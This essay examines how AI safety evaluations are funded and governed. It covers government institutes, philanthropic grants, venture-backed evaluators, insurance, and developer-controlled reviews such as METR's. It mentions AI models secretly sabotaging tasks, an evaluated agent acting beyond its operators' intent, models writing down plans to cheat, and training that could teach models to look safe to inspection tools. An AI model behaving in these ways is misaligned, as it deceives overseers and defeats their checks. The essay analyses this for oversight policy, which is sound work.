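Pooling the money is a sensible answer to the public-good problem described earlier. But developers share the public's interest in better alignment methods, so their contributions are little evidence of whether they would fund work that might embarrass them. A pooled fund for investigating incidents at its own backers would be a harder test of their willingness to do so.

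The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives one person much more discretion. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme funds research into ways to attach mathematical guarantees to an AI system's behaviour. A programme director designed the programme around this idea and chose teams to pursue it, instead of asking a committee to rank researchers' proposals. A sceptical panel might never have approved such an ambitious programme. However, a lot of money depends on one person's judgement, and the idea could be wrong.

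ARIA's budget suits risky, long-term research. The agency started with £800 million over five years and received £1 billion in the 2025 spending review, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. DSIT allocates it £220.0 million for 2026/27. Parliament also made the agency hard to abolish in its first ten years and exempted it from freedom of information requests.

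Matt Clifford, chair of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), accepted a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his public post. Chi Onwurah, a House of Commons committee chair, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked how the government would stop valuable information from passing between ARIA and the company, but didn't allege that any had. ARIA publishes annual accounts, but these wouldn't show whether a conversation had helped a developer.

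Three agencies run the US programme AI Forge: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research; the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university science outside medicine; and CAISI. The AI Action Plan had recommended that DARPA lead a programme with these partners on how AI models work internally, how to control them and how to make them withstand attacks.

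DARPA and the National Science Foundation know how to run large grant programmes, and CAISI knows how to test models. But IFP doubts that CAISI could spare anyone to work with DARPA on a budget of $26 million a year, and ASME reports that the administration wants to cut the foundation's budget. A partnership among the three could therefore leave DARPA, which has a military mission, setting most of the agenda.

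### How accountable is public money?

The strongest argument for public funding is that legislators can demand explanations from whoever spends it, though they don't always get them quickly. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to UK AISI's director that the institute had taken until September to confirm a meeting requested in July, and had then proposed a date when members were away. The institute appeared before the committee on 13 October, about three months after the request (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). UK select committees can summon private organisations too, but UK AISI also has a minister who answers to Parliament for its work.

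Accountability also worked after one of UK AISI's own tests went wrong. During the summer, an AI agent the institute was evaluating took actions its operators hadn't intended. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings, and Narayan described the incident to Parliament alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had disclosed their incidents too, so openness doesn't require public ownership, but public ownership does give outsiders someone to question when a disclosure is incomplete.

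But ministers have their own interests. In October, HM Treasury announced a package that included the extra money for UK AISI, another £60 million for a state fund that invests in British AI companies, and a biosecurity laboratory that will use credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that invests in AI companies, uses their products and wants them to create jobs may not welcome a report that a popular model is unsafe. Kalkar and colleagues warn of both industry and ideological capture in independent evaluation, and an institute whose mission changes with the government is exposed to the ideological kind.

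Public funding is also small compared with what developers spend. DSIT plans to spend £60 million, or roughly $80 million, on UK AISI this year. Anthropic's running costs are about 750 times that, at about $60 billion a year, based on the operating margin that Mowshowitz took from its accounts. But most of that money goes on training and serving models, which an evaluator doesn't need to do. The $1.1 billion safety budget assumed for Anthropic earlier is about 14 times UK AISI's planned funding.

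Philanthropists move faster than governments. Coefficient approved the Resolution grant in six weeks, while Congress was more than six weeks late with the 2026 budget. Philanthropists can also support work that a government dislikes. The case for relying only on public money for open alignment research is therefore weak, and a mixture of funders protects researchers if one loses interest.

The case for government funding is much stronger for tests that need secret information or a developer's unreleased models. A foundation can't give grantees access to intelligence on biological weapons or order a company to hand over a model. UK AISI can already run tests that need secret information, but it can't compel developers to provide unreleased models, however large its budget becomes. Parliament could change that with a law that would cost little compared with the £120 million it is about to spend.

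## Safety companies financed by investors

Investors want to get back several times what they put in, whereas governments and foundations can pay for safety work without expecting the money back. Investors therefore look for safety work that somebody will buy, which rules out a lot of useful research. But they have given a few young companies more money than most nonprofits in the field have received.

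### What a venture fund needs

Venture capital is money that specialist funds put into young companies in exchange for shares. A fund usually has about ten years to invest, sell its shares and repay the pension funds and other institutions that financed it. A $200 million fund that wants to return three times its investors' money would have to pay them $600 million.

1. Fees of 2% a year take $40 million over ten years. This leaves $160 million, or $6.4 million for each of 25 companies.
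2. The investors want $600 million back. The managers keep 20% of the profit, so the fund's shares have to sell for $700 million.
3. Each $6.4 million buys 15% of a company. Three later funding rounds, in which new investors each take 12.5%, reduce the fund's stake to about 10%.
4. The 25 companies therefore have to be worth $7 billion in total when the fund sells.

Most start-ups fail, so the fund can't count on 25 sales at $280 million each. It might instead get one sale at $5 billion, two at $750 million, five at $100 million and nothing from the other 17. The largest sale would supply $500 million of the $700 million. Nobody knows in advance which company that will be, so the fund wants each one to have some chance of becoming enormous.

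The investment contracts also encourage a focus on profit. Investors usually get their money back from a sale before founders and staff receive anything, so a modest sale can leave employees with very little. *In Pursuit of Good & Gold*, by Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, describes venture terms as a way to sharpen employees' incentives to pursue profit. It argues that adding a social goal is likely to increase the risks, because it may reduce profits and because incentives are harder to design for two goals than for one.

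### Which safety products are big enough

The example below assumes that a buyer pays ten times annual revenue. Investors often pay more for a fast-growing AI company, but the differences between the products are much larger than any plausible error in that multiple.

| Product | Customers | Annual price | Revenue | Sale price | Fund's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security tool for ordinary businesses | 5,000 | $100,000 | $500m | $5bn | $500m |
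| Testing software for companies that build on AI models | 300 | $500,000 | $150m | $1.5bn | $150m |
| Tests for help with biological weapons, or for loss of control | 6 | $5m | $30m | $300m | $30m |

The company in the last row would be a good business. It could employ 60 specialists at $350,000 each, including overheads, and have $9 million left for computing and profit. The fund would also get back 4.7 times its investment. But if eight of the fund's 25 companies did this well and the rest failed, the fund would collect $240 million, barely a third of what it needs.

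To reach $500 million in revenue, a testing company would have to charge each of its six customers about $83 million, roughly what the UK plans to spend on its AI Security Institute this year. A developer might be able to afford this, but it would probably hire its own testers for less. A law requiring the tests would bring in reluctant customers, but it wouldn't add many developers to the market.

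Tools for ordinary businesses have a much larger market. TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith* reports that more than 7,000 organisations run, test or govern AI agents with the company's software. Some may pay little or nothing, but an average of $43,000 a year across all 7,000 would give LangChain about $300 million in revenue, enough to justify its valuation at ten times revenue. Most of these customers want agents that work reliably and don't leak data, and few have reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help make a pathogen.

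### What the companies sell

| Company | Product | Funding round |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Tools for understanding and changing how models work internally | $150m in February 2026, at a value of $1.25bn |
| Irregular | Simulated cyberattacks on and by advanced models, and defences against them | $80m announced in September 2025, at a reported value of $450m |
| LMArena | Model rankings based on public votes, and private evaluations | $150m in January 2026, at a value of $1.7bn |
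| AIUC | A safety standard, certification and insurance for AI agents | $15m announced in July 2025 |

Goodfire is the clearest case of investors paying for what used to be academic safety research. It raised $7 million from Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures and others in August 2024 (Deng 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Anthropic joined the next round (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Investors in the February 2026 round included Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation also funds safety research (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). Lightspeed, Menlo and Salesforce have also invested in Anthropic, so several of Goodfire's owners stand to lose money if its tools reveal something damaging about Anthropic's models.

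Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they resist them. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have used its tests. The company looks like the six-customer business in the example, but investors probably expect ordinary companies to need the same defences later. They valued it at $450 million, already more than the six-customer business would be worth.

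Gray Swan sells automated attacks on AI systems, as well as filters that block such attacks. It also runs public competitions in which people try to make agents break their rules. In one, held with UK AISI, participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Zico Kolter, the OpenAI director who has advised UK AISI's Alignment Project, co-founded the company. Haize Labs sells a similar automated search for inputs that make a model fail, and has open-sourced some of its evaluation software. Both companies can sell to banks and software firms as well as AI developers, which gives them a better chance of growing large.

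LMArena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and LMArena turns the votes into a ranking. It started selling evaluations in September 2025 and by December reported sales at a rate of $30 million a year. Investors valued it at about 57 times that rate, which makes sense only if they expect very fast growth.

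Developers care about their LMArena ranking, and some are also LMArena's customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said that private testing was open to all developers. The practice began before LMArena's first venture round, so investors can't have caused it, but they have since given the company a reason to keep large developers happy.

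### Insurance as a reason to test well

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes a standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it and offers insurance to companies that pass. Insurance gives the tester a financial reason to be accurate. Suppose an insurer covers up to $10 million of losses from an agent, and the agent has a 3% chance each year of causing a loss that large. The expected claim is $300,000 a year. If testing and repairs cut the chance to 1%, the expected claim falls by $200,000 a year.

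But the insurer's incentive to prevent losses stops at the policy limit. If the limit is $10 million, the insurer loses that amount whether an accident costs $10 million or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller accident. A start-up that sells policies on commission for larger insurers has a weaker incentive, because those insurers pay the claims.

Armilla, a Canadian company that started by testing AI models, now offers insurance with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that a policy could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer can price that risk because it can measure accuracy often, but nobody has similar data on models that escape human control.

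*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments buying from leading developers require them to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This would probably help companies like AIUC, which has two staff among the paper's many contributors. The proposal still has merit, because a developer that needs cover would have to show its safety practices to an insurer that could refuse to provide it. Auditors with experience of claims might also learn which tests predict failures.

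### What happens when someone buys the company

A fund eventually has to sell its shares, and most successful start-ups sell to a larger company rather than list on a stock exchange. The buyers of AI security companies have mostly been network and cybersecurity firms, but AI developers have also bought testing and monitoring companies or hired their teams.

| Start-up | Buyer or new employer | What happened to the product |
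|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence, model testing and protection | Cisco, 2024 | Became part of Cisco's AI Defense product |
| Protect AI, security scanning for AI systems | Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | Became part of its Prisma AIRS product |
| CalypsoAI, attack testing and filters | F5, 2025 | F5 added it to its application security tools |
| Humanloop, evaluation and prompt management | Anthropic hired the founders and most of the team, 2025 | Humanloop closed its service |
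| Neptune, monitoring of training runs | OpenAI, agreed December 2025 | Neptune announced the end of its service to other customers |
| Promptfoo, attack testing and evaluation | OpenAI, announced March 2026 | OpenAI planned to build it into its agent platform and keep the open-source version |

The first three sales probably led more businesses to use the tools, because the buyers already had large sales forces. The sales also narrowed the products' purpose. A network security firm has good reason to improve a filter that blocks malicious prompts, but much less reason to pay for research on deceptive models.

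These sales were also smaller than the example fund above would need. F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI, and Protect AI reportedly sold for $650 million to $700 million. A fund with 10% of CalypsoAI would have received about $18 million, less than 3% of what the example fund needs. The AI security market is large enough to produce a $5 billion company, but these sales show that start-ups often sell well before reaching that size.

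The developers' deals did more to reduce the choice of independent tools. Humanloop's and Neptune's customers had to move elsewhere. Promptfoo's users were better protected because they could keep copies of the open-source code, inspect it and run it on any developer's models. But OpenAI can now decide which tests Promptfoo's staff work on next, so their evaluations may no longer be independent, even if the software hasn't changed.

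Customers sometimes leave a company that loses its neutrality. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which sells training data and runs model evaluations, for $14.3 billion. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties, and OpenAI wound down its work with the company. Both had reasons to worry about sharing their plans with a rival's partner. The risk of losing customers gives investors some reason to keep a safety company neutral while it sells to several developers, but much less reason to refuse a high price from one of them.

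In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire, an interpretability startup, for more than $5 billion (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*). According to the article, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken to the company several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

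The $5 billion price would be four times Goodfire's value in February and equal to the largest sale in the fund example. An interpretability company may therefore be able to satisfy venture investors without thousands of customers, if one developer will pay that much for its researchers. The sale might help OpenAI learn more about its own models, which would be good for safety, but other developers and outside evaluators could lose access to Goodfire's tools. Anthropic, as a Goodfire shareholder, would profit from a sale to its main rival.

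### How equity changes the incentives

Equity strengthens an evaluator's reason not to offend the developers that pay it. If the six-customer company loses one contract worth $5 million a year, it loses a sixth of its revenue. If the company is valued at ten times revenue, its owners also lose $50 million in company value. A nonprofit would lose the same $5 million, but its staff own no shares that would lose value. A company that sells a business tool to 5,000 customers would lose almost no revenue if it offended one of them.

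Investors also have a reason to keep methods secret, because a rival can copy a published test without paying to develop it. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a developer could train its model on the published questions from a dangerous-capabilities test and make the test useless, and because some questions are too dangerous to publish. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and error rates and let another evaluator, such as a government institute, check the hidden questions, though a company whose value depends on its method may resist publishing it.

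Investor funding probably has its least visible effect on what a company works on. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes a dispute over the company's move towards using interpretability to shape models during training. Customers have an obvious reason to pay for this, since it could make their models more reliable. The worry is that training a model to pass checks by a tool that reads its internal workings could teach it to look safe on those checks, making the tool less useful for catching problems later. Goodfire could fairly reply that understanding a model is of limited value if nobody uses the knowledge to improve it. But a company that sells both training and inspection would need to keep some inspection methods out of training, which may reduce its sales.

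Brundage and colleagues want both for-profit and nonprofit auditors, with strong protections for their independence. They propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and industry. Disclosure should cover investors as well as customers. Otherwise, someone who reads a Goodfire report on Anthropic's models would have to compare the two companies' funding announcements to discover that their investors overlap.

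### What investors can do that donors can't

The first argument for investor money is that companies can raise large amounts of it quickly. Goodfire raised $207 million in about 18 months. A donor can now give on a similar scale, as Coefficient did with its $160 million grant to Resolution, but very few donors can. Hundreds of venture funds can write a first cheque of a few million dollars, so a founder rejected by one has many others to ask.

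Equity also helps these companies recruit. A 0.5% stake in Goodfire was worth about $6 million at the February valuation and would be worth $25 million in a $5 billion sale, before dilution. A government institute or charity can't offer employees anything comparable, though some of the people these companies recruit are hired away from those institutions.

A company with enough customers can also keep working if donors lose interest, and it has to keep its tools useful so that customers keep paying. The best argument for venture money in safety seems to be that investors would mostly finance work that sells, so donors could spend their money on tests that customers won't buy.

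Many of these companies still live on investment rather than profits, which makes them vulnerable if investors lose enthusiasm for AI. Many donors are vulnerable in the same way. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading developers are to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. In such a crash, investors, developers and donors might all cut back at the same time.

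### Investors with a charitable purpose

Some founders try to protect their company's purpose through its legal form. Goodfire, for example, is a public benefit corporation. But that status doesn't stop its directors from selling the company to a developer, especially if the developer promises to use the technology for safety.

A nonprofit with voting control of an AI evaluator could go further and refuse to sell it to a developer. A nonprofit kept such control of UL Solutions, an American product-testing company, when it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024. Venture investors would probably pay less for the evaluator's shares, since refusing to sell to developers might exclude the highest bidder. In Goodfire's case, it would have ruled out the $5 billion purchase that OpenAI explored.

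Philanthropic investors can accept lower returns. In the earlier example, eight successful companies with six customers each brought in $240 million, far too little for a commercial fund that had raised $200 million. A charitable fund with the same results would recover all its money and have another $40 million to invest in the next group of companies. It could finance the evaluators that venture capital doesn't fund, as long as enough of them found steady customers.

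Charities have made fairly few investments of this kind. US private foundations can make program-related investments, which are loans, share purchases and other repayable funding with a charitable purpose. These count towards the amount a foundation must spend each year, but the foundation must spend any repaid principal again. *A grant isn't always the right tool* (Anderson and Brown, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of foundations use them.

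Halcyon Futures starts AI safety organisations and makes both grants and investments. According to Manifund, Halcyon offers nonprofits up to $3 million in early funding and invests up to $5 million in a company, sometimes much more. Halcyon says it has launched 30 organisations and companies, and that they later raised $500 million from others. The Swiss funder Macroscopic also invests in companies in its areas of interest. A $5 million investment can replace early venture capital but not a $150 million round, so a company that grows quickly will usually have to bring in ordinary investors, who may then outvote the philanthropic ones.

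Coefficient could change this, since it expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Such large stakes would create a conflict of interest, which Coefficient tries to avoid through an October 2026 rule of giving the shares to a malaria charity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says Coefficient will donate the shares immediately, and that by default Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, won't keep a stake either.

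### Does giving away the shares remove the conflict?

Suppose Coefficient pays $20 million for shares in a testing company and also funds a think tank that campaigns for compulsory tests. The law passes, and the shares rise in value to $100 million. Coefficient's support for the law has helped produce an $80 million gain, but the rule sends that gain to the Against Malaria Foundation, so critics of the law have a much weaker reason to question Coefficient's motives.

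The separation isn't complete, because Coefficient is also one of the malaria charity's main supporters. In August 2026 Coefficient announced a $276 million grant to the charity and provided $212 million of it (Coefficient Giving, 2026). In November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $2 billion for GiveWell's malaria grantmaking. If the charity received $100 million from the testing company's shares, Coefficient might give it $100 million less and spend that money on something else, in which case the shares would have benefited Coefficient.

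This probably matters little in practice. The malaria charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so money from the shares is more likely to buy extra bed nets than to replace Coefficient's grants. That money will also take years to arrive. Coefficient could strengthen the rule by promising to ignore the value of the shares when it decides how much to give the charity.

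Coefficient may have a larger conflict of interest that the rule doesn't cover. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two organisations expected to handle most of the new AI philanthropy. Giving away shares in a small testing company won't make Coefficient independent of Anthropic if Anthropic's founders become its main donors.

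The testing company's own conflicts also remain. Its founders, staff and other investors still have shares, its customers are still the companies it tests, and a developer can still offer to buy it. The rule might even make such a sale more likely, because Coefficient could vote against it for safety reasons, whereas the malaria charity's trustees have a duty to the charity's mission and would normally want the highest price. A minority shareholder often can't block a sale, but Coefficient could negotiate a veto over sales to developers when it invests, and transfer that veto to an independent nonprofit before it gives the shares away.

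## Evaluations arranged and paid for by the developer

Outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so the developer can influence an evaluation even when someone else pays for it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers control the terms whether they invite an unpaid evaluator or hire one, and that hiring adds a conflict of interest.

### From invitation to publication

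Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in six weeks and asks an outside group to check whether the model would secretly sabotage work people give it. The evaluation has seven steps.

1. Invitation. The developer chooses the evaluator and often the question. It can avoid groups that have embarrassed it before, or ask only about risks on which it expects the model to do well.
2. Contract. The two sides agree what is confidential and who approves publication. The developer has the stronger position, because it can find another evaluator but the evaluator can't get the model elsewhere.
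3. Payment. The developer may pay a fee, or the evaluator may rely on donors. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay outside testers and that payment never depends on the results. But the next contract still could.
4. Access. The developer can provide only the finished product, or it can add internal versions, staff interviews and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A tester who sees only the answers could miss a plan to cheat that the model had written down.
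5. Time. The developer decides how long before the launch to share the model. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of "razor-thin" deadlines.
6. Review of the draft. The developer can correct mistakes and remove secrets, but it can also press for milder wording.
7. Release. The evaluator may publish the full report, or the developer may quote parts of it in its own. A report that appears after the launch can't affect the decision to launch.

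The amount of time a developer allows for an evaluation can change the result even if the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose the model sabotages one task in a thousand and the evaluator can run 500 tests a week. After one week, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. After six weeks and 3,000 tests, it is about 95%. A developer that allows only one week therefore has about a 61% chance of getting a report that finds no sabotage, even though the model sabotages tasks.

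Deadlines for these evaluations have been short. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch, which left little time to act on a bad result. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the published version left out some context about the interim report, details of a checklist of assurances, and longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that none of this affected the conclusions.

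### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Confidentiality agreements can also hide who paid for a test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote with more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI funded it, but the two organizations' agreement stopped Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch introduced the test, on which leading models scored under 2%, without mentioning OpenAI's funding |
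| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, and Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper |
| January 2025 | After a contractor complained online that many contributors hadn't known, Epoch said OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions |
| Later that month | Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a further set of about 50 |
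| April 2025 | Epoch tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10% |

Epoch apologised and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to write problems for an AI developer, so the secrecy mattered to them even if it didn't affect any scores.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The drop from 25% to 10% doesn't show that it broke this agreement, because the released o3 was a different version, OpenAI may have used more computing power per problem, and Epoch's later test used a different set of problems. But a developer with the solutions can gain an advantage without training on them. For example, it could run several versions of a model on the test and keep the one that scored best. Outsiders had no way to rule this out in December 2024, when the only o3 score came from the company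 that had paid for the test and owned the questions.

Epoch has changed its rules since then. On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a project. In March 2025, Coefficient gave it $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. A newer part of the test uses unsolved problems, which have no answer key for a developer to obtain in advance.

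Epoch still works for OpenAI, which it lists as a partner for two FrontierMath projects in 2026. It gives dollar amounts for most of its large donations but none for its commercial work, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from developers. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, because it expects any gains to come when its work matters most. Roth Tran makes a similar argument for charities, but a group that scores AI models has a stronger reason than most charities to avoid those shares.

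### An evaluator that developers don't pay

METR relies on donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect.

METR also refuses gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of leading AI companies. The phrase "at the direction of" covers grants that an Anthropic employee recommends through a donor-advised fund. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Refusing these gifts could be expensive, since Anthropic's staff and the company match may have about $66 billion to give.

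Like Astralis's policy, METR's rule doesn't cover outside investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Their support creates a weaker conflict of interest than a fee from Anthropic would, because those donors don't need METR to approve a particular model and METR has many other supporters.

METR's experience in early 2026 suggests that an evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on its goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which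 non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but couldn't veto it. Earlier agreements had required the companies' approval for some reports.

METR is unusually candid about the limits of this arrangement. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved its information for publication, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Companies could also redact or anonymise information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explains that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies.

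The right to leave silently is probably the most serious of these concessions, because the public report could have looked the same if a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn after a bad private report. Avoiding comparisons is also a drawback, because a customer or legislator who learns that one company is much worse than its rivals can put pressure on it. But METR was asking companies to join a voluntary pilot with no precedent, and stricter terms might have left it with fewer participants or none.

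METR has found a better way to handle changes that follow a developer's comments. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It explained the differences in an appendix and recommended reading the original. Publishing both versions takes almost no extra work, and it lets readers judge whether a developer fixed a problem or merely got the evaluator to stop mentioning it.

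### Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI

Redwood Research, which was funded by gifts, went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to investigate an accident. Three researchers spent six days there, for a total of 18 working days. At $350,000 per person a year, that is about $29,000 of staff time, plus time for preparation and writing. Either OpenAI or a donor could easily have paid for this, so the investigators needed OpenAI's consent much more than its money.

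In an incident inquiry, an outside victim may be able to check the developer's answers, which isn't possible in tests before a launch if the model hasn't yet harmed anyone. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, so OpenAI couldn't have hidden the event and would have found it risky to mislead investigators.

A developer can choose its investigators and decide when they have seen enough. If investigators need an invitation, incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed are the least likely to get an inquiry. After two incidents of its own, Anthropic planned a METR review alongside its internal analysis, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

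### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could watch a model develop during training instead of first seeing it a few weeks before release. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter written in response, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, listed conditions for the companies to meet.

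Anthropic then hired the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess their alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, two and a half times the UK AI Security Institute's planned budget. In late 2025, METR (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. The $1 billion figures are forecasts of spending on capacity, though, not prices for evaluations.

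Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluations, and that Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's business selling services built on Claude, Anthropic's model, may be a larger conflict of interest than the fee. Accenture already had a group dedicated to that business, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A company of Accenture's size could afford to lose an evaluation contract, but a report that made its clients afraid of Claude might hurt a much larger business. Accenture also has a reason to be strict, because those clients would be angry if it approved a model that then harmed them.

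Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators shouldn't sell advisory services to the companies they evaluate, a rule they borrow from financial auditing. Accenture sells its services mostly to Anthropic's customers, so the rule, taken literally, might not apply to it. A useful rule would also have to cover firms that resell a developer's product.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In reply, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves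 reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

Anthropic announced better terms for METR two days after the Reuters story. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic gave up any veto but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

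Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat more independent than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its inspectors, choose a friendlier regulator or decide which facts the inspectors may report.

METR's published reviews show what different terms have produced.

| Review | The developer's power over the text | What happened |
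|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Three kinds of detail removed; conclusions unaffected, according to METR |
| Four companies, early 2026 | No approval; each company could redact its own information or leave silently | Some supporting detail removed without a note |
| Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes of wording and method |
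| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

The third row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly light review of a single Anthropic document. Anthropic had the most legal control over this review but removed nothing from it. METR learned far more while doing the fourth review, and Anthropic removed much more from that one. An evaluator with deep access will therefore often publish a smaller share of what it knows, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of its independence.

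The fourth review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), describes Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information", which is much wider than the narrow categories in the October terms announced three weeks earlier. Either those categories are broader than they sounded or the assessment had separate terms. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

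METR did publish a disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the company's August risk report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic probably did not want that published in the month of its share listing. This is good evidence that an unpaid evaluator can report an awkward finding, but it doesn't show what a paid one would have done with the same access.

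Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that trust is a poor basis for safety standards while the science is so young. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so they need to see the evidence to find out which methods work.

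### Why developers want control

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Anthropic said it made its November redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research has to examine how Anthropic does that research, so the best evidence of risk may also be the information competitors most want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also argues that some safety information could help malicious users.

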